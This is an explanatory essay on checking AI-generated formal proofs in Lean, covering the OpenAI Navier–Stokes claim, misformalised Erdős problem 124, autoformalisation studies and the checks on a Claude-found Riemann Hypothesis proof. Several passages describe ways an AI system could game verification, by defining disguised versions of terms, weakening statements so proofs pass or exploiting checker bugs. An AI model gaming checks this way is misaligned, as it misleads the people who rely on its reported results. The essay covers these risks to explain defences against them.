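But *f* will then usually become infinite too, which C forbids. OpenAI's system had to find a flow in which the terms on the right grow without bound but cancel so precisely that their sum stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built singular flows from infinitely many layers, but the force was not smooth enough.

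OpenAI says its result resolves the Millennium problem, though it does not intend to claim the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society wrote more cautiously in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the problem may have been resolved. Howlett (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the proof seemed eligible for the prize, but only through "a controversial loophole".

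The critics have a reasonable case. A fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest, so all the motion in OpenAI's example starts with the force. The example therefore doesn't answer whether a fluid can break down on its own. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that a singularity is more interesting without a boundary, because then "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff", and a critic could say the same of a singularity without a force. OpenAI replies that the force stays smooth and finite, so the breakdown comes from the fluid's own motion.

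The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated one question as decisive, whether breakdown under an applied force satisfies Clay's formulation. It does, because Statement C explicitly allows a force. Whether Clay should have included C is a harder question. The institute said it offered four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem", but critics think C leaves out the heart of the problem.

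The options without a force are also not the opposites of the ones with a force. If an unforced flow can break down, C follows, because zero counts as a permitted force, but a breakdown under some other force does not imply that an unforced flow can break down. Skrivan noticed in January that A and C might both be true, since every unforced flow could continue for ever while some forced flow breaks down. The Lean proof therefore strongly supports the claim that OpenAI solved Clay's problem as written, but gives no warrant for believing that an unforced fluid can break down.

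### Erdős problem 124

A similar dispute arose in late 2025 over a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Take some whole numbers *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ, all different and at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dₖ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

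Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version from DeepMind's library to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, which found a proof within hours. Alexeev noticed that the Lean statement had "= 1" where the accompanying comment had "≥ 1", so the theorem covered fewer cases than intended. He corrected the statement, and Aristotle proved that version too.

But that version allowed the power *d*⁰ = 1, which makes the problem surprisingly easy. The powers of all the bases can be listed in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. For any number *x* on the list after the initial 1s, the powers of each base *d* below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Summing over the bases shows that the numbers before *x* total at least *x* − 1.

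If the earlier numbers can make every total from 0 to S, and *x* is at most S + 1, then with *x* included they can make every total from 0 to S + *x*. Each new power extends the range without leaving a gap, so every whole number is a sum of the required kind.

In a 1996 paper, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question, which excludes the 1s. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are then 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, which cannot add up to 5. The question is whether every large enough number can be made. The bases must also have no common factor, since without the 1s, powers of even bases add up only to even numbers. Aristotle's proof did not settle this version, which remained open at the time.

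The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle had proved the version stated in those two papers, which was weaker than the result Erdős probably wanted. The "=" was a misformalisation, but the missing condition was a mistake in the original English, and a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved it.

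### How often translations go wrong

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reviewed the 488 school and olympiad problems in miniF2F, a widely used set that gives each problem in both English and Lean, and found that the two versions did not match for more than half of them. That count includes simplifications as well as outright errors, so it doesn't mean that half the Lean statements were useless.

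They also tested AI systems on the whole task of reading a problem in English, translating it into Lean and proving it. An attempt counted as a success only if the proved statement matched the original problem. Published success rates were 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proving, which would give about 67 per cent for the two steps together if successes were independent. The best combination achieved about 36 per cent. After the researchers corrected the problem set, the best result was 70 per cent, so faulty problem statements had caused much of the shortfall.

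Autoformalisation is an AI system's translation of ordinary language into formal statements or proofs. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025) studied translation alone in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*. The best methods they tested translated up to 45.1 per cent of undergraduate-level statements correctly. The methods struggled with a further 619 statements from research projects unless also given the surrounding definitions.

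The researchers judged whether a translation had the right meaning by comparing it with a reference version written in Lean. The translation passed if a limited set of automatic tactics could derive each version from the other. They checked this method against 3,752 human-labelled examples.

The limit on the tactics is necessary because any two theorems imply each other. A prover that can prove both "1 + 1 = 2" and Fermat's Last Theorem can derive either from the other by ignoring the premise, so without the limit, "1 + 1 = 2" would pass as a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. A correct translation may still fail if the limited tactics can't find the connection. For theorems that have already been proved, logical equivalence is therefore too weak a test of translation, although Quanta Magazine describes the remaining human task as making sure that the Lean statement is logically equivalent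 to what mathematicians set out to prove.

Both studies used 2025 models, and the systems that produced the 2026 proofs are much stronger, so the 45 per cent figure is probably out of date. But the errors in miniF2F are still informative, because many researchers used that set for years without correcting them.

### Statements from a vetted library

One remedy is to have other people write the statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's library of 2,615 Lean statements, including 1,029 open research conjectures. An AI system that takes its target from the library can't choose a convenient statement for itself.

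Lean experts review contributions, but reviewer Yaël Dillies said in the January discussion that he had merged wrong statements the week before. Wide use helps expose such errors, because when an AI system finds a suspiciously easy proof of an open conjecture, the formal statement is often wrong. Dillies pointed out that companies might keep these discoveries to themselves, because rivals who don't know about the correction are at a disadvantage. Eric Wieser suggested adding known results on the same subject to the library. AI systems would probably prove those long before the open problem, and failed attempts or oddly short proofs could reveal errors in the shared definitions.

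A library statement also keeps any defect of its source, as in Erdős problem 124.

### Matching the theorem to the statement

A good reference statement helps only if the submitted proof proves that exact statement. An AI-generated project might define its own version of "prime" and then prove a theorem that looks identical to the one in the library. SafeVerify, a tool that Rute recommended in 2025, addresses this by comparing two files. A trusted file contains the statement and any definitions it needs, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the submitted file contains the full development. SafeVerify rechecks the proof, lists the axioms and confirms that the theorem in the submitted file has exactly the trusted statement.

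At the time, SafeVerify handled only single files and did not check their imports, so Rute suggested running another checker over the rest of the project. Comparator, the tool in Lean's strictest validation procedure, does the same kind of matching. In a December 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute urged people to test Comparator thoroughly before a major result depended on it, and to decide how to specify target theorems. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes repository includes instructions for running Comparator.

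Comparator removes the need to search hundreds of thousands of lines for a disguised definition, but someone still has to read the trusted file. If the person making the claim supplies that file, an independent reader should examine it or write a new one. Comparator would have accepted Olšák's proofs about the faulty Navier–Stokes definitions, because the proofs were valid for those definitions.

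### Translating back into English

People who can't read Lean can ask an AI system to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original claim. Naskręcki's project used OpenAI's Codex for this. The method takes little effort and catches many mistakes, such as a missing condition or an impossible one, like requiring a prime number to equal 4.

Translating the Lean back into English works less well when a wrong statement looks like a familiar right one. A translator might render `fermat_refuted` as "there is an *n* greater than 2 for which the equation has a solution", which is what its author meant, but the Lean statement means something different. Misleading names make this worse. Removing names and comments first helps, as does using a different model from the one that wrote the Lean, but even a careful English translation may be ambiguous.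 Readers also need translations of the definitions, since a faithful translation of the last line won't show that an earlier line defined "solution" badly.

### Testing the definitions

Programmers test a function by trying it on inputs for which they know the answer. Mathematicians can similarly prove small theorems, or test lemmas, about a definition. DeepMind's file on Navier–Stokes has several about divergence:

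- the divergence of the zero flow is zero;
- so is the divergence of any constant flow;
- the divergence of a sum of two smooth flows is the sum of their divergences;
- multiplying a smooth flow by a number multiplies its divergence by that number.

All four are true of divergence, but they would also be true of a faulty definition that gave every flow a divergence of zero. The requirement that a flow be "divergence-free" would then exclude nothing. The file's definition is correct, and one more test would confirm that it doesn't have this fault. A flow that moves outward from a central point, with velocity equal to position measured from that point, should have a divergence of 3 in three dimensions.

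The best tests characterise a definition uniquely, so a wrong definition cannot pass them. Rute mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project that checked a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze in Lean and had such tests for each definition. An AI system can write the proofs of these tests, since the kernel checks them. People still have to read the tests and decide whether they state the expected properties, but that is often easier than reading the definition. A mathematician who struggles to follow how a library constructs the real numbers may still recognise the properties that uniquely characterise them.

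### Simplified restatements

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) proposes restating the whole theorem in simpler terms. He directed AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude, that wrote over 320,000 lines of formal mathematics in 37 days. No person reviewed the proofs. For each result, the agents had to produce a simplified statement and a kernel-checked proof that the full statement implies it. Hickey calls these restatements certificates, though they differ from solver certificates, which record a computation.

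A formal version of the theorem that there is always a prime between a number and its double might say that π(2*n*) − π(*n*) ≥ 1 for every positive whole number *n*, where π(*n*) is the number of primes up to *n*. A careful reader would have to look up Lean's definition of π and check whether subtraction that stops at zero changes the meaning. A restatement could say that for every positive *n* there is a number *p*, greater than *n* and at most 2*n*, whose only divisors are 1 and *p*. This version uses neither π nor subtraction, so the reader can skip both checks.

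The full theorem implies the restatement, so a reader who understands the restatement correctly won't believe anything stronger than what the agents proved. She can ignore the full version if the restatement is all she needs. But the restatement may leave out something important. In the example, if it omits the upper limit 2*n*, she learns only that there are infinitely many primes.

The kernel can't check whether a restatement leaves out too much. Every theorem implies "1 + 1 = 2", so an agent could give that as the restatement of any result and pass the check. Restatements can also be long. For the chip project, they came to 1,884 lines, far fewer than the about 20,300 for the verified compiler, operating software and related hardware tools, but still a lot for a person to read carefully.

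Hickey accepts that people must say what they want and read what the system proved. His agents first write the objective in ordinary language, other agents search it for gaps and inconsistencies, and a recorded interview settles what the human meant. Nobody may then weaken a formal statement to make a proof succeed. According to Hickey, no incorrect proof entered the record, while the list of mistakes that the kernel and agents caught reached number 256, including some about the meaning of statements. He is a specialist in formal methods reporting on his own project, so these figures don't show how many misleading statements a less experienced user would have accepted.

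## Can anyone know a theorem whose proof nobody can follow?

When Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, he posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no mathematical paper. According to the Hindustan Times, a footnote in the note said that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". So even he could not vouch for the proof by having followed it. A day later, people who had no part in finding the proof declared it correct. Whether they were entitled to depends on what they had checked.

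### The formal statement

The zeta function begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value when *s* is a complex number with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all those other points have real part 1/2, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they can be.

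Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a log of checks he ran at MIT, quotes Mathlib's version of the claim. With its conditions in a different order and its notation slightly simplified, the definition is:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

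Two details could have gone wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so the definition excludes that point. Mathlib's value there is about −0.98, not zero, so the exclusion makes no difference, but it saves readers from having to check. The expression `1 / 2` would be 0 if Lean read it as whole-number division, but because `s.re` is a real number, Lean reads it as one half.

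Most of the meaning lies in `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib defines elsewhere in a complicated way. Only one function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of *s* exceeds 1 and is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` has both properties. The definition has also been useful in other proofs. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe building this part of the library, formally stating the Riemann Hypothesis, and using the same theory to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes. All of this existed before Alpöge's proof, so neither he nor Claude could choose a convenient statement.

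### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. The Spanish technology site Xataka lists them:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published on 21 November 2026 by the communities that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, reported good results on all four. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof file. Two programs, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in a separate file, which contained only that statement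 and imported only Mathlib. Several checkers had then accepted the exported proof, which contained no code that could interfere with them.

Sutherland's log gives more detail about the checks as they stood at 22:05 UTC on the day of the announcement, including the ones that had not succeeded.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Listing the axioms | Only Lean's three standard ones |
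| Official kernel, on each compiled file | Accepted all |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Lean4Lean, on each compiled file | Accepted all, five only after a rerun |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined |
| Official kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |
| Comparator, complete run | Still running |

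The five reruns are harmless. Lean4Lean stops after a set number of steps, and five long calculations exceeded that limit but passed when Sutherland raised it. In the two declined checks, the released versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support a kind of definition it uses. The newest version of con-leche did support that kind of definition.

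The communities' statement, published about sixteen hours after this version of the log, reports that the official kernel had by then accepted the exported proof. It also lists con-ron among the checkers that had examined the proof, without saying which version. An updated con-ron may have finished by then, but Sutherland's log supports only con-leche's result. The lack of a confirmed con-ron result matters little, because con-ron mainly guards against compiler errors, and nanoda, which is written in a different language from con-leche, had also accepted the proof.

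A sceptic might worry more about Claude's part in the checking. Claude found the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The check would not be independent if everything depended on Claude's reports, but nanoda and the official kernel are older programs written by other people. Sutherland also published the exported proof, so a reader can download the file and run a checker without using Claude. He included a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered a single character.

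### Later checks and the prize

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines, meant to be readable, and a compact one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version the next day and that his tools found no errors. Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

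The short versions reduce the worry that the proof relies on a trick hidden somewhere in the original's 17 million lines. Whoever rewrote it would have had to keep any such trick or replace it with a real argument, and a trick is easier to spot in a file 200 times smaller. Claude also did the rewriting, so the two proofs are not independent. Still, by the end of November nobody had substantiated a fundamental error in either, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

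The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, has not recognised one. Its rules, which don't mention AI, require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In a BBC interview quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said of the prize, "We haven't decided." The delay is therefore not a judgement that the proof is doubtful.

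Most of the public criticism has been about things other than correctness, so one can agree with critics such as Brian Conrad and Eugenia Cheng and still believe the theorem. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad, of Stanford University, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Cheng, writing in *The Observer*, compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a feat of engineering but not of mountaineering.

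James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain of the result before the checks were complete. Afterwards Sutherland put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* argues that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This overlooks the possibility that the statement being checked is wrong. It also understates the chance of simultaneous bugs, because one misunderstanding can affect several checkers. The official kernel and nanoda had shared such a bug until August.

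An invented example shows how the evidence combines. Suppose that in early November someone thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a genuine proof would appear that month, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that a fake would appear and pass every check. Once some proof has passed every check, a genuine one is a thousand times likelier than a fake. Suppose also that she was already 95 per cent confident that the hypothesis was true, as many number theorists were. A fake would leave that confidence where it was. For the hypothesis to be false, the proof must be a fake and her earlier belief must be wrong too, which has a probability of about

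0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. She should be more confident in the theorem than in the proof.

A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem made almost no difference to anyone's confidence in it. Before Anthropic formalised the theorem, Buzzard thought Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s was 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Number theorists had been reading and using that proof for thirty years. Nobody had read Alpöge's proof, so nearly all the warrant for its validity came from the checkers.

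### Tymoczko on proof and experiment

Philosophers first discussed this situation after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof of this four-colour theorem relied on a computer check that no person could do by hand. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) reports that Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,936 configurations and spent thousands of hours of computer time checking them.

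Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof. On his account, a traditional proof is convincing, can be written in a formal system, and is *surveyable*, meaning a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. In the four-colour proof, a report of what a computer had done filled a gap in the surveyable argument. Tymoczko called this an experiment. Trust in the report rests on the reliability of a machine and its program, so he concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem partly on empirical grounds.

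Tymoczko also told a story about Simon, a Martian mathematician so brilliant that his colleagues accept his results even when he says only that the proof is too long to write down and that he has verified it himself. In time, "Simon says" becomes an accepted justification on Mars. Tymoczko asked how an appeal to a computer differs from an appeal to Simon.

In one respect the Riemann proof fits his description better than the four-colour theorem did, because Alpöge published no readable argument, whereas Appel and Haken published one with a computer filling in one part. Sutherland's log also resembles a laboratory notebook. It records software versions, processor threads, finishing times and which runs he repeated with different settings.

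The comparison with Simon shows how trusting a prover differs from checking a proof. If Alpöge had reported only that Claude was sure of its proof, mathematicians would have been in the position of the Martians, who have only Simon's record to go on. That record is little evidence of whether he has made a mistake this time. But Alpöge released every step of this particular proof, in a form that anyone's checker could examine.

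That difference also answers a worry about luck. Someone who holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery can be 99.9999 per cent sure it will lose, but many philosophers would deny that she *knows* it, because she would have exactly the same evidence if it were about to win. By contrast, a gap in the proof would very probably have changed the checkers' evidence, since one of them would have reported an error.

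Tymoczko's requirement that a proof be surveyable has drawn objections too. Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what a proof is. A proof that is too long for its readers to survey is still a proof. Some proofs were already that long before computers were involved. The classification of the finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, takes around ten thousand journal pages, and most mathematicians who use it rely on colleagues for its proof.

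Whether anyone can survey a proof may also depend on which version they have. Someone who read one line of Lean every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 23 years for Alpöge's 17.4 million lines, but only a little over five weeks for the compact version. Understanding the compact version would take far longer than reading it, but is within human reach. The proof lost 99.6 per cent of its length in five days, although Yu and Jia had suggested in 2025 that machine-written proofs, unlike earlier very long proofs, seem to resist compression.

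### Burge and a priori warrant

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge argued that mathematical knowledge can be *a priori* even when it relies on a computer proof. A warrant is *a priori* if its force doesn't come from sense experience. People need their eyes to read a proof in a book, but the look of the ink is not part of their reason for believing the theorem. Burge thought that accepting a result from another person or a computer can work the same way. In his view, a person who understands a message that presents something as true is entitled to accept it unless she has a reason for doubt. Seeing the message on a screen only makes that understanding possible.

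Burge and Tymoczko can agree about the theorem's subject matter. The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeros of a function, and it would still be a necessary truth if everyone who believed it had learned it from a newspaper. They disagree about the kind of warrant people have for believing it. Saul Kripke had earlier used a similar example to separate the two issues. Someone who learns from a computer that a large number is prime has learned it from experience, although others could prove it by thought alone.

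Burge's entitlement lasts only while there is no reason for doubt, and by November 2026 there was one. Readers who had followed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture knew that Lean's kernel and nanoda had both accepted a proof of a falsehood in July. To set that doubt aside, they would need to know that the developers had fixed the bugs, that the checks used current versions, and that different programs gave the same result. They could learn these facts about software only from experience. Burge's account therefore seems to fit a reader who had never heard of the bugs better than it fits an expert, whose warrant is stronger but also more empirical.

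Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey applied Burge's view to modern AI in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They agree with him about the four-colour theorem, because Appel and Haken's program carried out reasoning of a kind that people use, only faster. With a large neural network, however, nobody can say which steps led to the answer or whether they amount to mathematical reasoning, so the answer alone cannot give anyone a priori knowledge. They argue that attaching a proof checker solves the problem, provided that the checker automates the way people check proofs. People can then gain a priori knowledge of the theorem even if the network remains opaque and its proof is too long to survey.

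Their proposal closely describes the Riemann case, which came two years later. Claude is opaque, the proof is too long to survey, and the kernels check each step as a patient logician would. The proposal also explains why the source of the proof matters so differently from the source of the verdict. But the bugs cause the same difficulty for Duede and Davey as for Burge. A buggy checker may automate human proof-checking almost all the time, and only experience shows whether the proof at hand is an exception.

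Whether a warrant is called empirical matters little to someone deciding what to believe, because empirical warrant can be excellent, as it is for the measurements that makers of precise instruments take. The label matters more to a philosopher who holds that mathematical knowledge must be a priori. On that view, if the only proof of the Riemann Hypothesis were one that nobody could follow, it would be a theorem that nobody yet knew.

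### Proof as a social process

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which argued against a movement to prove computer programs correct. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it, finding simpler versions, generalising it and using it elsewhere, not because a chain of formal steps exists. Mistakes tend to come to light in this process. A long formal verification that nobody wants to read gets none of this attention.

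DeMillo and Lipton (2026) return to the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a response to OpenAI's release in October of 722 AI-written manuscripts, 162 of them with machine-checked proofs. They write that producing arguments now takes almost no effort while human attention remains scarce, so a company that publishes hundreds of results at once is asking mathematicians to sort through them without pay. In their view, an unreadable proof doesn't function as a proof. They invite AI companies to choose one theorem, send a representative to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and answer questions from the audience.

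In November, Alpöge would have struggled to explain and defend the proof. Mint (2026) quotes him saying he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. If mathematical knowledge requires that somebody can do both, nobody knew the theorem on the day the checkers accepted his code.

The social process has a mixed record of finding errors in very long proofs, though. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. They had done everything that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis could ask of readers, and their remaining doubt led Hales to formalise the proof.

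The Riemann proof also went through a social process, but the community read and criticised what it would use to judge the proof, rather than the proof itself. Specialists had examined Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Programmers had spent the summer attacking the checkers, then publishing and fixing the bugs they found. Dozens of people compiled the code and compared results. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that reliability comes from repeated use and criticism, and a checker that examines every proof in a library gets far more of both than any single theorem does.

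Others have also started to build on the result. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of functions. Its formal proof adds three axioms that stand for published theorems. According to Root.cz, an independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly those three, but someone who knows the mathematics still has to confirm that each axiom matches the published theorem it stands for.

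### Knowing that and understanding why

When the proof came out, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said he did "not yet" understand why the Riemann hypothesis was true, in remarks reproduced in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. But he said the computer checked proofs much more strictly than he did, so a proof that passed its check would very probably satisfy him too once he had worked through it.

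A small theorem shows the difference. The sums 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 are 1, 4, 9 and 16, and in general the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². One can prove this by induction, because adding the next odd number to *n*² gives

*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)².

The calculation leaves no doubt, but a reader may still wonder why squares come into it. Enlarging a square of *n* rows of *n* dots by one row and one column takes *n* dots along the side, *n* along the top and one in the corner, or 2*n* + 1 in all. Each odd number is therefore the size of the border that turns one square into the next. Someone who sees this could also work out what happens with cubes, which the calculation alone would not suggest.

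A checked proof can let people know that a theorem is true without giving them any insight into why. DeMillo and Lipton compare such a proof to a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and conclude that a manuscript is effectively useless if nobody can learn a new idea from it.

A mathematician can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many proved results have the form "if the generalised Riemann Hypothesis holds, then …". DeMillo and Lipton remark that nobody systematically edits mathematics to remove such "if" clauses. But if the hypothesis were proved, a single step of modus ponens would remove the clause and transfer warrant to the conclusion.

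For example, each round of the Miller–Rabin test for composite numbers uses a random number called a base. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, every composite number *n* fails the test for some base no larger than 2(ln *n*)². For a number of 100 digits, that is at most about 106,000. Anyone who finds that a number passes for every base up to that limit has therefore proved it prime, with no chance of error from random choices. Alpöge's code covers the version of the hypothesis that Bach's result needs. The practical gain is small, since faster ways of proving primality exist, but a person can use the test this way without knowing anything about how Claude's proof works. Her warrant also depends on Bach's argument, which people have checked in the ordinary way.

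Without understanding a proof, nobody can judge where else its method would work, explain why an earlier approach failed, or teach the idea to a student. Mathematicians care about these things at least as much as about the answer. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard was "super excited" by the result, but called it "slightly unsatisfying" to owe the proof to an AI and pointed out that nobody fully understood it yet.

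People have begun to understand the proof, however. Rubinstein has set out the core of the argument in 15 steps, with help from several AI systems. One of its central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. In a simple version, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in absolute value must be zero. The proof constructs mathematical objects for which the two requirements conflict, and this eventually yields the critical value 1/2.

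The 22 November version of Rubinstein's exposition is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a version of 1,155 pages, and another project published one of 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on these longer texts, and no independent mathematician had reviewed them in full. Sernau's team said that no mathematician had read all of its short version either, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

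An exposition of this kind can be wrong even though the Lean proof is right, because no kernel checks the English. A reader who finds page 400 convincing might be following an argument that isn't in the formal proof. But she can look up the corresponding lines of Lean when a step seems doubtful. Yu and Jia propose something like this as a general requirement, so that every proof would have a version that its reader can follow and that stays close enough to the original. They admit that nobody has a standard measure of how much meaning a summary may lose, and that some proofs may have no version that people can understand.

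### Has trust only moved?

DeMillo and Lipton's most serious objection concerns the checkers. A proof checker is a program written by fallible people, compiled by another program, and run on an operating system and a chip. Anyone who accepts its result trusts all of these. They argue that verification has hidden the need for trust rather than removed it. They cite a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler can insert malicious code into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself, without leaving any trace in their source code.

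Yu and Jia raise the same regress and give a hardware example, the 1994 flaw in Intel's Pentium chip that made it divide some numbers incorrectly. These critics are right that formal verification still requires trust. DeMillo and Lipton are also right to object to the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page, because no program can guarantee that.

If a proof passes a working checker, it doesn't matter how the AI model arrived at it, so a reader doesn't have to trust the model's own reasoning. The reader trusts the checker instead of a system whose workings nobody understands. The Hindustan Times describes modern AI models as fuzzy and statistical, and Lean's checker as an older, hyper-literal style of computation. The two are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

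The program people now trust is also much smaller than the proof. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines, and Alpöge's code is some 2,000 times longer. The compiler and operating system are large, but people already rely on them for nearly everything else they do with computers, and nobody built them to get this theorem accepted.

Strangers can also repeat the test. Sutherland estimates that the fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, and on 64 threads it took under four minutes. According to ITHome, an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact version in an hour or two. An outsider has no comparable way to repeat the judgement of twelve referees who say they are 99 per cent certain.

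Repeating the check with different tools is also the best defence against Thompson's attack. The checkers that accepted the full proof include the official kernel, nanoda, which is written in Rust, and two others, one in C# and one in Java. A corrupted compiler for one language would not affect programs in the others. To fool every checker, an attacker would have to corrupt several compilers, or something beneath them all, in ways that produced the same wrong answer.

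Finally, all formal proofs share the same few checkers, so anyone who finds and fixes a bug while working on one theorem makes every other check more trustworthy. But DeMillo and Lipton warn of a "Single Point of Collapse," in which one false lemma slips into a shared library, people can derive anything from it, and the damage spreads to every proof built on it.

The danger would be serious if checkers examined each lemma once and never returned to it. In the Riemann case, the checkers started again from the beginning. The exported file contains the new code and the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses, and con-leche checked all 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other entries in it. If a bug turns up in a checker later, people can fix it and recheck the whole file.

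DeMillo and Lipton also say that nanoda missed the false Collatz disproof because it shared a blind spot with Lean's kernel, but the two programs had unrelated bugs. A better example would have been the flawed test for propositions, which both programs contained until 21 August. That shared flaw supports their general point that agreement between checkers is weaker evidence than it looks.

The same regress arises when a person checks a proof. A mathematician trusts her eyes, her memory of earlier pages and her sense of when a step is obvious, and she can't verify these without using them. If knowledge required verifying everything we trust, nobody would know any theorem with a long proof, including those that people have read and discussed for a century.

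There may eventually be a way to test the result without a proof checker. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Masullo became public. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on the Riemann Hypothesis for almost twelve years without AI, using a completely different approach. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers the proof credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says the draft is not fit for submission. If other mathematicians read it and find it correct, people who distrust Lean will have a separate reason to believe the theorem.

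## Can an AI system's own judgement of a proof replace a formal check?

A kernel can check only proofs in its own formal language, and mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary prose. A language model can read a prose proof in minutes and report whether it is correct. People call this AI proof checking, but they also use that phrase when an AI system writes a formal proof and a kernel checks it.

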